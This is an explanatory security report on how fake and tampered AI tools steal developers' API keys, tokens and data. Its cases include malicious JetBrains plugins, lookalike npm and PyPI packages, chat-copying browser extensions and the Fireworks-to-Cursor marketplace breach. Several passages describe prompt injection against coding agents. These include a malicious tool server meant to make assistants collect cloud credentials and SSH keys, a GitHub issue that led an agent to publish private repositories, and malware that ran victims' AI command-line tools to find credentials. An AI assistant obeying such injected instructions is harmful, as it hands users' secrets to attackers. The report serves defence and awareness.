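# Credential theft through AI tools and what it means for the security of model weights and AI agents

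## AI tools, their credentials and the software supply chain

In credential theft through AI tools, an attacker uses the software people install to work with AI to get into their computers and copy the keys, tokens and passwords stored there. The software may be a fake that imitates a known AI product, or the real product with malicious code added by the attacker. The thief, or whoever buys the stolen secrets, can use them to run expensive AI models on the victim's account. Many of the secrets also give access to the victim's source code, cloud servers and publishing accounts, which attackers can use to steal from more people. Software developers are the most attractive targets because they install many tools and keep many secrets on one machine.

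### What a developer installs

The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those models on their own servers. Customers send requests over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The software around the model is on the developer's own computer.

Many AI tools come as extensions, which are add-ons for a browser or code editor. Online stores called marketplaces distribute them, such as the Visual Studio Marketplace for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension runs with the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, connect to the network and start other programs. An extension that only needs to display a chat window therefore has the same access as one that manages a whole project.

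To write a program that calls an AI model, a developer usually installs a package, a unit of reusable code, from a registry, a public site that distributes packages (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). One installation brings in many packages, because the installer also fetches whatever each one depends on. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) puts the number at dozens or hundreds per project, too many for the person installing them to review.

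An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out steps itself. Command-line agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in the developer's terminal, where they read a project, edit files, run tests and push the result to a code-hosting site. Developers get them from the vendor's installer or from a package registry.

Agents access files, databases and online services through programs called tool servers. Most follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Some run remotely, as Anthropic's guide for server developers explains, and others run on the user's own device. In the official MCP tutorial, the AI application downloads a local server as an npm package and runs it with the permissions of the user's account. According to the tutorial, the user will approve each action, but that approval covers only what the model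 asks the server to do, not what the server's own code does while running.

MCP has its own registry, which lists servers and checks that a publisher owns the name it publishes under. The registry leaves code scanning to npm, PyPI and similar sites, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, so trust rests on a web address or a location on disk.

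The newest kind of add-on is the skill, a bundle of written instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts. The agent reads the full instructions only when a task seems to call for them, and it can run the scripts without reading them. A skill can therefore do harm through its code or through written instructions that the agent follows. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit any others. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) observes that people share skills much as they share browser extensions or packages. Several products accept skills, including Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and the agent OpenClaw.

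### The credentials on the machine

All of these tools need login credentials. Ganesan (2026) writes in *Agent Authenticator*, a proposal for a safer kind of agent login, that agents mostly inherit whatever credentials the developer already has. Nearly all of these credentials are bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it from any computer for everything it permits.

| Credential | What it is | What it opens for a thief |
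|---|---|---|
| API key | A long secret string that lets a program use a paid service in its owner's name and on its owner's bill | The service, such as an AI model, until the owner cancels the key or a limit stops it |
| Session token | A secret that a browser or app keeps after login | The account, as if the thief were the logged-in user |
| Cloud credential | A key or saved login for rented computing | Servers, stored data and often the AI models that the cloud company sells |
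| Code-hosting token | A secret that lets programs act on a site such as GitHub | Private source code and, if it permits writing, the power to change that code |
| Registry token | A secret that lets its holder publish packages | New releases under the victim's name |
| Signing certificate, with its private key | The means by which a company marks software as its own | The power to pass malware off as that company's software |
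| Short-lived token | A credential that a service issues for one task and that expires within minutes or hours | The same access as a longer-lived credential, briefly |

A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, does not protect against the use of a stolen session token. The token is proof that the login has already happened, so a thief who replays it never sees the login page, as Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Session tokens are unrelated to the tokens that AI models process, which are the small chunks of text by which companies measure and charge for a model's work.

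Where these secrets are stored matters as much as what they give access to. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code stores its login in the encrypted Keychain on a Mac, and on Linux and Windows in a file that by default only the user's own account can read. OpenAI tells users to treat Codex's login file like a password because it contains access tokens. Restricting a file to one account keeps out other people who share the computer, but does little against a malicious extension or package, which runs as that same user. For this reason, the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), prefers the credential stores built into Windows and macOS to any plain file.

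Tool servers make the problem worse. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets services issue limited, expiring tokens after a browser login. Popular setup guides often recommend putting the key directly in a configuration file, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), and people then publish those files by accident. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets and database connection strings 14%, so a file written to connect a chatbot can end up giving access to a company's database.

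GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services during 2025, up 81% in a year. This is a vendor's measurement and depends on what the scanner looks for. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) also cautions that a detected secret need not have been live or misused. Stolen data is a better guide to what thieves find. GitGuardian examined the data taken by Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading attack on npm packages in late 2025, and found 33,185 distinct secrets from 6,943 machines, just under five per machine. Each secret appeared about nine times on average, so deleting one copy would have achieved little. Of the machines, 59% were build runners, unattended servers that test and package code automatically.

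### Why thieves want AI keys

A thief can quickly make money from a stolen AI key. AI companies charge by the token, and the newest models cost the most. According to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers set no limit on an account's usage and bill at the end of a cycle. The owner may therefore learn of the theft only after the spending.

Some of the biggest providers limit customers' spending, though the limits are loose. According to its *Billing* page, Google caps monthly spending on the Gemini API at $250 for new paying customers and $2,000 at the next tier. The cap rises to at least $20,000 a month once a customer has paid $1,000 in total and thirty days have passed since their first payment. Corporate accounts that pay by invoice have no such cap. New users start on prepaid credit, and their keys stop working when the balance reaches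 zero unless they have turned on automatic top-ups.

OpenAI likewise assigns each organization a monthly limit by tier. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that customers can add a lower limit of their own, but it blocks requests only if they turn on enforcement. Spending alerts send a message but don't block requests. An assigned limit can be far above actual use. *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes its author's company, which spent about $200 a month and had an allowance of $200,000. At the time, the author could find no hard limit to set. An aggrieved former developer used 108 million tokens on one of the company's keys before the author noticed that the account had automatically topped itself up twice in a day.

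Stolen access is also easy to resell. Relays, also called transfer stations, resell access to AI models by passing customers' requests through accounts they control. Buyers need only a key from the relay, which they receive instantly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers fed exposed credentials into a relay within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Kirk, of the login-security company Okta, mentions a bill of the same size in very similar words, so the two may well be describing the same incident. He also reports that a software architect found $25,000 of unauthorized use on his bill, and that sellers offer access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. Not all of that cheap access is stolen, since some sellers use free trials and start-up credits.

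Both companies sell products against this kind of fraud and choose which cases to publish, so their worst cases don't show the typical loss. The incentive to steal keys doesn't depend on those cases, because a key billed only for use can run up thousands of dollars in charges overnight. A batch of keys is therefore worth stealing even if most of them turn out to be dead.

### Fake tools and tampered tools

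A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. The best-known example is the compromise of SolarWinds' network-management product Orion, in which about 18,000 customers downloaded an infected update. Ladisa and colleagues reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blogs and incident reports, and compiled a tree of 107 ways to get malicious code into open-source software, linked to 94 real incidents.

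For AI tools, most of the attacks in that tree take one of two forms. In the first, the attacker creates a new malicious extension, package or skill that promises something useful, often under a misleading name. A malicious package whose name or branding imitates a genuine one is called a lookalike package. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) sorts these imitations by technique. Some add a plausible prefix or suffix to a real name, some alter the name slightly, and some borrow a famous brand so that the package seems to come from that company. The last technique probably works unusually well with AI products, because so many are new that users have not learned which package is the official one.

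In the second form, the attacker tampers with a genuine tool, for instance by stealing a maintainer's registry token and publishing a poisoned update. The victim has made no mistake, because the tool's name and publisher are correct and the update may install automatically.

Checking a tool's name and publisher catches a fake but not a tampered release of a genuine tool. To avoid a tampered release, users need a way to verify that it came from the project's source code, or they need to wait long enough before installing it for someone else to notice the problem. A fake tool that steals a developer's registry token also lets the attacker tamper with every genuine package that developer maintains.

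### Model use, agent control and weights

News reports tend to speak of attackers "stealing AI", which runs together three quite different prizes.

The first is use of a model. A stolen API key lets the thief query the model at the victim's expense and under the victim's name, but it may give no other access. Claude Code can create a token for automated jobs that lasts a year. According to Anthropic's documentation, this token can only make model requests. A thief who took it could use the victim's subscription, but could not open a remote session with the victim's agent or reach the services connected to the account.

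An attacker can get someone else's agent to act with that person's files and permissions without stealing a key. In a 2025 case that Ganesan describes, an attacker posted a malicious issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue then opened private repositories and published their contents, using a token the attacker never held. In another case, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, ran victims' own AI command-line tools to help find credentials, and collected 2,349 of them from 1,079 developers' machines.

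Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. An API key lets its holder send requests and receive text, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Someone with a key can still imitate the model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Unit 42 warns that rival states could use relays to do this to leading models. This can produce a capable competitor, but not a copy of the original.

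A provider can cancel a stolen key, but it cannot recall stolen weights, and its filters and account bans no longer apply to whoever runs them. To get the weights, a thief needs access to the systems of the company that holds them. Developers at AI companies install extensions and packages like everyone else, so an ordinary credential theft could provide part of that access, though the thief would still have to get past the company's internal defences.

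### From installation to misuse

An attack of this kind moves through installation, theft, resale and misuse, and defenders have different controls at each stage. At installation, marketplaces and registries can review what people publish, and users can adopt a release delay, which means installing a new version only after it has been public for a set time. Publishers can supply a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a package. They can also switch to trusted publishing, in which the build system logs in to the registry with short-lived tokens, so there is no stored secret to steal.

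What the malware then finds depends on how many long-lived secrets the machine holds and where they are stored. The resale value of those secrets depends on how soon their owners revoke them and on key scoping, which limits what a key can do, where it can be used from, how long it lasts and how much it can spend. When someone misuses a stolen key, the AI company can step in with safeguards such as model refusals, filters, account checks and bans. Account checks are harder in this case because the requests come through a real, paying customer's account.

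## Extensions and packages that pose as AI tools

A fake AI tool can steal a secret by prompting the user to enter it. Genuine assistants that send a developer's code to OpenAI's models also need an OpenAI API key, so a settings page with a box for the key gives the user no reason to hesitate. A fake tool can also steal other tools' keys and tokens without prompting the user, by reading the files that hold them.

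A fake AI tool that asks the user for credentials gets only what the user types in, often a single key. One that searches the disk can steal saved browser logins, publishing tokens and keys for several services, but it behaves like ordinary malware, so security software has more to detect. The plugins found on the JetBrains Marketplace in June 2026 only asked users for credentials.

### The JetBrains plugins

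JetBrains makes code editors, such as IntelliJ IDEA, and runs a marketplace for extensions, which it calls plugins. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* (Makari, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found at least 15 plugins there that stole API keys for AI services. They came from seven publisher accounts and shared one codebase, which the attackers had renamed and repackaged for each listing. The earliest versions appeared at the end of October 2025. Nine of the 15 had DeepSeek, the name of a Chinese AI company, in their titles, and they offered help with routine tasks such as reviewing code, writing tests and describing changes.

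The plugins worked as advertised. To use one, a developer pasted in a key for a provider such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or SiliconFlow and clicked "Apply". The plugin saved the key and at the same time sent an unencrypted copy to the attackers' server. The interface did not show this. Anyone able to monitor the connection could also have read the key.

Kurmi (2026) reports in *15 Malicious JetBrains Plugins Stole AI API Keys from 70,000 Developers* that the plugins' code sent only keys that matched a format OpenAI uses, and skipped any it had already sent. Some developers may therefore have entered another kind of key without losing it. JetBrains still told users to treat every key they had entered as exposed, which is sensible because replacing a key takes little effort.

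The plugins also had a paid tier. Users who paid a small fee received an API key from the attackers' server, and the plugin then used that key instead of their own. Makari calls this bizarre, since no legitimate business would give strangers a working, unrestricted key to a paid service. Makari theorizes that the keys came from the plugins' other users, who would have been unknowingly paying for the paid tier's requests.

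The evidence for that theory is circumstantial. The same server collected keys and gave them out, and stolen keys would have cost the operators nothing. But neither Makari nor Kurmi traced a particular key from a victim to a customer, and the operators could have obtained keys another way, such as from accounts with free trial credit. *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Steal API Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) presents the theory as a hypothesis, while Kurmi says the keys were likely stolen and then describes the cycle as fact. Theft seems the most likely source, because an operator who bought the keys honestly would have had to cover unlimited use out of a small fee.

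JetBrains received reports of the campaign on 16 June 2026. By the next day it had removed the 15 plugins, banned the seven accounts and marked the plugins as broken. Marking a plugin as broken disables it in each user's editor the next time the editor starts (JetBrains, 2026). JetBrains found no sign that the attackers had reached its source code or internal systems. Its staff had reviewed the plugins before listing them, but its automated checks did not look for this kind of behaviour.

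Disabling a plugin didn't protect keys that users had already typed in, so JetBrains asked those users to revoke their keys and look for unexplained spending on their AI accounts. Kurmi, who works for the security company StepSecurity, found the attackers' server still answering requests on 19 June. It ran on rented space in Beijing and had a Chinese-language login page, which suggests Chinese-speaking operators but doesn't identify them. Kurmi takes the live server as a sign that the attackers could still be exploiting stolen keys. Even without the server, a copied key works until its owner or the provider cancels it.

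### Lookalike packages

A package's code runs when the developer installs it or first uses it, so it doesn't need a settings page. Attackers have named packages after AI products since at least November 2023, when one account uploaded gptplus and claudeai-eng to PyPI.

The two packages' descriptions promised access to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude, with examples of how to send messages. According to Kaspersky's *JarkaStealer in PyPI repository*, the packages differed only in name and description, and both used a demo version of ChatGPT to convince users that they worked. Someone who installed claudeai-eng to use Claude was therefore using ChatGPT. In the background, the packages installed JarkaStealer, an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, tokens and keys from an infected computer).

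JarkaStealer took screenshots and stole browser data and session tokens for apps such as Telegram, Discord and Steam. Kaspersky did not describe it as specifically targeting AI keys. The AI names served to attract victims to a general-purpose infostealer, which its developer rented out through Telegram and whose source code had also leaked. Kaspersky (2024) announced the discovery in November 2024, about a year after the upload, and said the victims all appeared to be individuals rather than organizations. One visible warning sign was that the publisher's account was only a couple of days old when both packages appeared.

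By 2026 attackers were looking for AI credentials as well. In February the security company Socket reported a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes it as at least 19 npm packages published under two aliases. Their names resembled those of popular programming utilities, cryptocurrency tools and AI coding assistants, and Field Effect (2026) lists Claude Code and OpenClaw among the products they imitated. The malware was a worm, so it spread by itself, using the npm and GitHub accounts of people it had already infected.

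SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes a theft in two stages. The malware took npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cryptocurrency keys immediately, and normally collected more data a few days later. SecurityWeek reports that the second stage searched password managers. The malware also collected API keys for AI services (nine providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine) and tested whether they worked, which suggests that the attackers meant to use or sell them.

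SANDWORM_MODE also tried to use the victim's own AI assistant to steal credentials. It added a malicious tool server to the settings of four coding assistants: Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server carried a prompt injection, text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. This one was meant to make the assistant gather the victim's cloud credentials, npm tokens and the SSH keys used to log in to remote computers. An assistant that followed it would have searched for them using file access that the user had granted for other work.

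The presence of such instructions does not show how often assistants followed them, but it does complicate the clean-up. According to Field Effect, npm and GitHub removed the packages. Removing a package from a registry, however, does not undo the malware's changes to the assistant's settings on the victim's machine.

A month later, on 20 March 2026, a package called gemini-ai-checker appeared on npm, supposedly to check tokens for Google's Gemini. VPN Central's *Fake Gemini npm package steals Claude, Cursor, and other AI tool secrets* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the research blog Cyber and Ramen, which found that the package downloaded the rest of its code after installation. One part gave the attackers remote control, another stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and a third watched the clipboard, which many people use to copy passwords and keys.

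The remaining part searched the victim's files, including the folders of six AI tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, PearAI and Eigent AI. These folders can hold keys, settings, project instructions and past conversations. Stolen conversations are useful to an attacker even without a working key, since they can reveal source code and how a company's systems fit together.

OpenSSF's *MAL-2026-2763* (2026), an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation's database of malicious packages, confirms that gemini-ai-checker contained malicious code and credits Amazon's scanner with finding it. The list of targeted tools comes from the Cyber and Ramen analysis. The malware belongs to the OtterCookie family, which Microsoft has linked to Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign that approaches software developers with fake job offers. So the attackers were probably an established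 group that had added AI tools to its existing targets.

The publisher of gemini-ai-checker had two other npm packages with names unrelated to Gemini. Both were still available when the research came out, although gemini-ai-checker had disappeared just before 1 April.

Similar cases followed in 2026. In March, the security company JFrog found a fake OpenClaw installer on npm that stole passwords, browser cookies, SSH keys and wallet data, according to Digital Watch's *Malicious npm package targets developers with Openclaw impersonation* (2026). The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports that codexui-android, a widely used add-on for OpenAI's Codex, stole developers' login tokens for a month before it was exposed.

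In late June, at least seven npm packages appeared that imitated products of Anthropic, OpenAI, LangChain, Ollama and others. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* (2026) traced them to a security startup. Scripts that ran on installation collected data about the victims' code repositories, SSH setup and cloud identity. A security company might publish such packages to measure how many people would install them, but these packages still sent the victims' data to a stranger.

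### Fake installation pages

Attackers can bypass package registries by imitating a vendor's website. Users install many command-line tools by copying a command from the vendor's site into their terminal, and a convincing copy of that site can supply a different command. NordVPN's *Fake Gemini CLI scams* (May 2026) described three separate but related operations that used the name of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. One ran fake websites aimed at Mac users, another offered malicious installers for Windows, and the third published lookalike packages on npm.

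A fake site has some advantages for an attacker over a fake package. Nobody reviews it before it goes up, it requires no publisher account, and no central store can remotely disable what people installed. There is also no public install count, so its reach is harder to estimate than a package's. NordVPN sells security products and did the research itself, but the method is old.

### Browser extensions that copy chats

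Some browser extensions collect people's conversations with chatbots, a practice known as prompt poaching. The Hacker News (2026) reports on two ad blockers in the Chrome Web Store, Smart Adblocker with 90,000 users and Adblock for Browser with 10,000. A researcher, Jean-Marie R., found that both recorded conversations on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. The extensions also recorded which model the person used and what kind of account they had.

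These extensions were working ad blockers and did not pose as AI tools. The Chrome store had carried them since 2022 and 2023, so their owners probably added the recording later through an update. Users who checked them carefully at installation would have found nothing wrong. The only notice of the recording was a vague consent line about "Enhanced Protection".

The security company Koi has reported cases with many more victims. In December 2025 it described "privacy" extensions whose operators sold the AI conversations of 8 million users, and in January 2026 it reported AI extensions that leaked the code of 1.5 million developers. The second case is more like that of the JetBrains plugins, because the extensions offered AI features and the victims were programmers.

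Copied chats can expose credentials because people paste configuration files and error messages into chatbots when they want help, and those sometimes contain keys. Copied code can contain keys too. A thief might also use the account type to target users with expensive subscriptions, though nobody has shown that the ad blockers' owners did this. The Hacker News says it is unclear whether copying chats and code breaks Google's policies for extensions.

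### Why permissions give little protection

A phone app usually has to ask before it can read the user's contacts or location, but code editors mostly have no equivalent. *Understanding plugin security*, a JetBrains help page, says that plugins have the same access as the editor itself, as extensions do in Visual Studio Code. The JetBrains editor doesn't limit plugins with detailed permissions or isolate them from the rest of the system. The page was last changed in June 2025, a year before the campaign came to light.

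An extension may also be able to steal keys that the user never gave it. In 2026 the security company LayerX reported that the AI code editor Cursor stored API keys where installed extensions could read them. An extension that changed the editor's colours could therefore have taken the key that the user had entered for Cursor's AI features. Cursor replied that users set the trust boundary, which in practice means that installing an extension counts as trusting it.

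Cursor has a point, because an extension that runs with all of its user's rights can look for secrets in many places, and moving one key somewhere safer would leave the others exposed. But a key that any extension can read is easier to steal than one in the operating system's credential store, where Trail of Bits recommends keeping such secrets, and the code that steals it can look less suspicious. A user who installs a colour theme has no way of knowing that it could expose their OpenAI account. In its reply, Cursor describes who bears the risk today but gives users little information for judging it.

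JetBrains suggests that users check a plugin's download numbers, reviews and update frequency, as well as the vendor's openness and "Verified Vendor" badge. It adds that high download numbers and good reviews do not guarantee safety, and that the badge confirms who a publisher is, not what its code does. In the June campaign, the attackers' listings carried fake five-star reviews, and their download numbers may also have been fake. These signals are better at separating popular plugins from obscure ones than at identifying plugins that steal credentials.

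Stricter permissions would stop only some of these thefts. Limiting each extension to its own files would have blocked an extension from reading Cursor's stored keys, and a similar limit on packages would have blocked gemini-ai-checker from searching AI tool folders. Neither limit would have stopped the JetBrains plugins, because they needed the key and an internet connection to do their advertised work, and a sensible user would have allowed both. The plugins sent the key to a server that didn't belong to any AI provider, which was the sign of theft. A permission listing the addresses an extension may contact would have revealed this if somebody had checked the list.

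JetBrains now recommends that developers choose AI agents that use the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard it supports together with the editor company Zed. The agent runs as a separate program that exchanges structured messages with the editor, instead of as code inside it. This limits what the agent can do to the editor but doesn't by itself limit what it can do to the computer, because it would still run under the developer's account unless something else confined it. The agent would also still need a key.

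### What download counts show

Almost every report of a fake tool comes with a download count, and readers tend to take it for the number of victims. The JetBrains case shows how far apart the two can be. Makari gives a count for each plugin, and together they come to 69,990:

| Release date in Makari's list | Plugins | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 7 | 7,630 |
| January and February 2026 | 4 | 4,853 |
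| April 2026 | 1 | 278 |
| 9 and 10 June 2026 | 2 | 53,298 |
| No date given | 1 | 3,931 |

Two plugins account for 76% of the total. If the dates are those of first publication, as Kurmi assumes, each plugin gathered more than 25,000 downloads in about a week, while the most popular earlier plugin took five months to reach 3,498. That would be unusually fast growth for two unknown publishers with near-identical products. The dates could instead be those of the latest version, in which case the downloads may have built up over a longer time. The attackers may also have inflated the numbers, which Makari says is easy to do. heise online's *Multiple plugins for JetBrains IDEs steal API keys* (2026) notes that nobody can determine how many of the downloads the attackers generated themselves to make the plugins look attractive.

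Even genuine counts would overstate the number of thefts. One developer may have installed several of the plugins or the same one on two computers, others will have looked at the settings page without entering a key, and the code forwarded only keys of a certain format. Kurmi's headline claims that keys were stolen from 70,000 developers, which goes well beyond this evidence, and the article itself says that the counts may not be genuine. The number of people whose keys were stolen could be a few thousand or much lower, and JetBrains' notice gives no estimate.

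Download counts from package registries have a similar problem, because many downloads are automated. Build servers may fetch the same package on every run, and security companies download new packages to scan them. For a package with very few downloads, such as the fake OpenClaw installer with roughly 178, automated traffic could be a large part of the total. The three packages from the gemini-ai-checker account had just over 500 downloads combined. For gptplus and claudeai-eng, Kaspersky reports more than 1,700 downloads in over 30 countries, while The Hacker News (2024) lists 1,748 for one and 1,826 for the other, so Kaspersky's number is probably per package. OpenSourceMalware reports about 20,000 downloads for the June lookalikes.

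Browser extension stores show the number of users, which comes closer to the number of people exposed. That count can still include people who installed an ad blocker but never opened a chatbot, and so had no chats to steal.

Download counts can also understate the harm. SANDWORM_MODE spread through its victims' own accounts, so the downloads of the original 19 packages would leave out anyone infected through those accounts. One installation on a maintainer's laptop can do more harm than a thousand on test machines if the laptop holds a token for publishing a widely used package. GitGuardian's figure of 6,943 machines for the Shai-Hulud 2 attack is more reliable than any download count because it came from the stolen data. For the JetBrains plugins, the comparable data would be on the attackers' server.

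## Attacks on genuine AI tools and their suppliers

An attacker who alters a genuine AI tool can reach people who already have it and trust its name, many of whom receive new versions automatically. With a fake tool, the attacker has to persuade each victim to install it.

Tampering with a genuine package can have a much larger reach than publishing a lookalike. The lookalike packages gptplus and claudeai-eng took a year to reach roughly 1,700 downloads each. LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models, had more than 95 million downloads a month when attackers tampered with it in March 2026, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The altered versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, and at that rate LiteLLM averages about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes. Probably far fewer people received the malicious code, since many downloads are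 automated or request a specific older version.

Editors in the Visual Studio Code family normally update extensions automatically. Package installers usually fetch the newest compatible version unless the developer pins the package, which means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people who never chose to install LiteLLM might have received its altered versions through agent frameworks or tool servers that depend on it.

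People are more likely to notice a problem with a popular tool, though. PyPI blocked the altered LiteLLM within about 40 minutes, whereas the fake JetBrains plugins lasted more than seven months. The attacker also needs a way to publish under the genuine name, which usually means stealing a credential first. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker gained a way to publish under the name of the code editor Cursor by first attacking one of its suppliers.

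### From a supplier's key to Cursor's marketplace

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, on its own servers and sells access to them. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models, and had given it a key to a storage bucket, a container for files on rented cloud storage, to share data with it.

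On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. As David (2026) recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the company first reported that the intruder had accessed API keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. At that point, it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after Unit 42 had joined the investigation, Fireworks said that the intruder had also accessed account and billing information and, for some customers, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed a second intrusion, on 24 October, through a cloud company that hosted its research machines.

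Cursor gave its fullest account on 13 November, in *An update on our recent security incident*. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy files from the bucket. The key gave read-only access.

The bucket held agent traces, which are records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent. Most dated from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode and whose sessions Cursor was allowed to use to train models. Fewer than 0.05% of those users had traces in the copied data. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, including the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers.

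The attacker used the leftover credentials to get into several online tools that Cursor relied on for its own work. Cursor does not say whose credentials they were. Some probably belonged to its employees, since a customer's key would not normally open those tools.

Those tools gave the attacker archived source code that was not in production, customer support data and emails, usage figures, contact details, and summaries of some agent conversations. The tools also held credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

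Cursor says that a credential stolen from its internal data then let the attacker place files in the cache behind its extension marketplace. Cursor's editor is a modified version of Visual Studio Code with its own marketplace, which takes extensions from a public store called Open VSX and serves users cached copies. On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache. Open VSX never carried the malware.

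The attacker therefore did not need to break into Anthropic or steal its publishing account. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the altered copies carried the extension's real identifier. A developer who looked up the extension in Cursor would have had no reason to suspect it. Microsoft said that its own marketplace and the Claude Code package on npm were unaffected, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

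The altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, said the extension affected at most 5,000 users. That number includes everyone who requested the cached versions in question, and Cursor has not said how many computers ran the malicious code.

Making the first key read-only did little to limit the damage, because the old training data it gave access to contained credentials with broader permissions. The attacker eventually became able to change software that thousands of developers were about to install.

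### What failed in the attack

The extension gathered details such as the computer's name, the user's name, the operating system and the email address in the user's settings for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. It also took the names, but not the contents, of environment variables, which developers often use to store keys. It did not collect passwords or API keys. Its main purpose was to install a backdoor so that the attacker could log in later and explore the computer.

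The backdoor could not have worked on most machines because turning on remote login needs administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked. The malicious code also contained errors. Cursor's notice is somewhat inconsistent about how much failed. According to one passage, the whole step would fail except in unusual cases where Cursor was running with administrator rights. According to a later passage, the extension still added the attacker's login key and left behind scripts that kept trying to connect.

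The second description is the safer one for users to act on, and Cursor's advice follows it. Removing the extension may not remove the scripts, so Cursor published clean-up tools and told affected users to replace any credentials accessible from their machines. The hosting company also took the attacker's server offline at Cursor's request, so the scripts had nothing to connect to.

The attacker never entered the separate code-hosting system from which Cursor ships its editor, and the keys that sign Cursor's releases were not exposed. An attacker with access to that system could have tampered with the editor, which would have put far more than 5,000 people at risk.

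Its monitoring was less effective. Cursor says its systems detected the unauthorized activity, after which it deactivated the key it had given Fireworks and began revoking other credentials. It lists these steps before the altered extension but doesn't date them. If the list is chronological, Cursor was already revoking credentials when the attacker used one it had not yet revoked. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

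### What Cursor changed

Cursor stopped using Fireworks to run models and cut off its access to shared data. It replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, even those it had no reason to think were exposed. It also checked the other extensions in its marketplace, rebuilt the marketplace and redeployed its production systems.

Two of the changes address the causes more directly. Cursor now scans its code repositories and other internal data for secrets, which should catch some of the credentials that people leave in files and support messages. It has also expanded network restrictions, where suppliers allow them, so that a stolen credential does not work outside its intended location.

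A network restriction would have stopped a thief who took the Fireworks key and used it from an unrelated computer. It might not have stopped one working from Fireworks' own machines, where the intruder ran an unauthorized workload on 24 October. Cursor has not said where the attacker was working from when copying the traces, so it is hard to judge whether the new restriction would have prevented this attack.

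### Other customers of Fireworks

Uber and Notion also traced incidents to Fireworks. David writes that on 7 October the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber learned of the theft from Fireworks two days later and then cut the connections.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was warned much later. Its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) dates the first warning to 2 November, when only synthetic test data was thought to be involved. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might also have reached customer data. Two days later, Fireworks confirmed the final set of affected data, which included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI assistant.

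The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the affected workspaces' transcripts had no label showing who had written them, and none included the results of the assistant's tool calls. Leaving out those results probably kept some secrets out of the transcripts, since they can include the contents of files and settings. Notion still told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

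Notion's experience shows a weakness in relying on a supplier to report its own breach. Notion acted within a day of the first warning, but that warning came almost four weeks after Fireworks first found misuse of its credentials. The time between the leak and the warning may have been shorter, because Notion's data could have leaked in the second intrusion, on 24 October. The attacker already had copies of Notion's files by the time Notion deleted them.

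### LiteLLM and the keys in a gateway

A company that uses models from several providers often puts a gateway between its own software and those models. The gateway passes each request to the right provider, which lets the company switch models easily and track spending in one place. To do this, the gateway needs a key for every provider.

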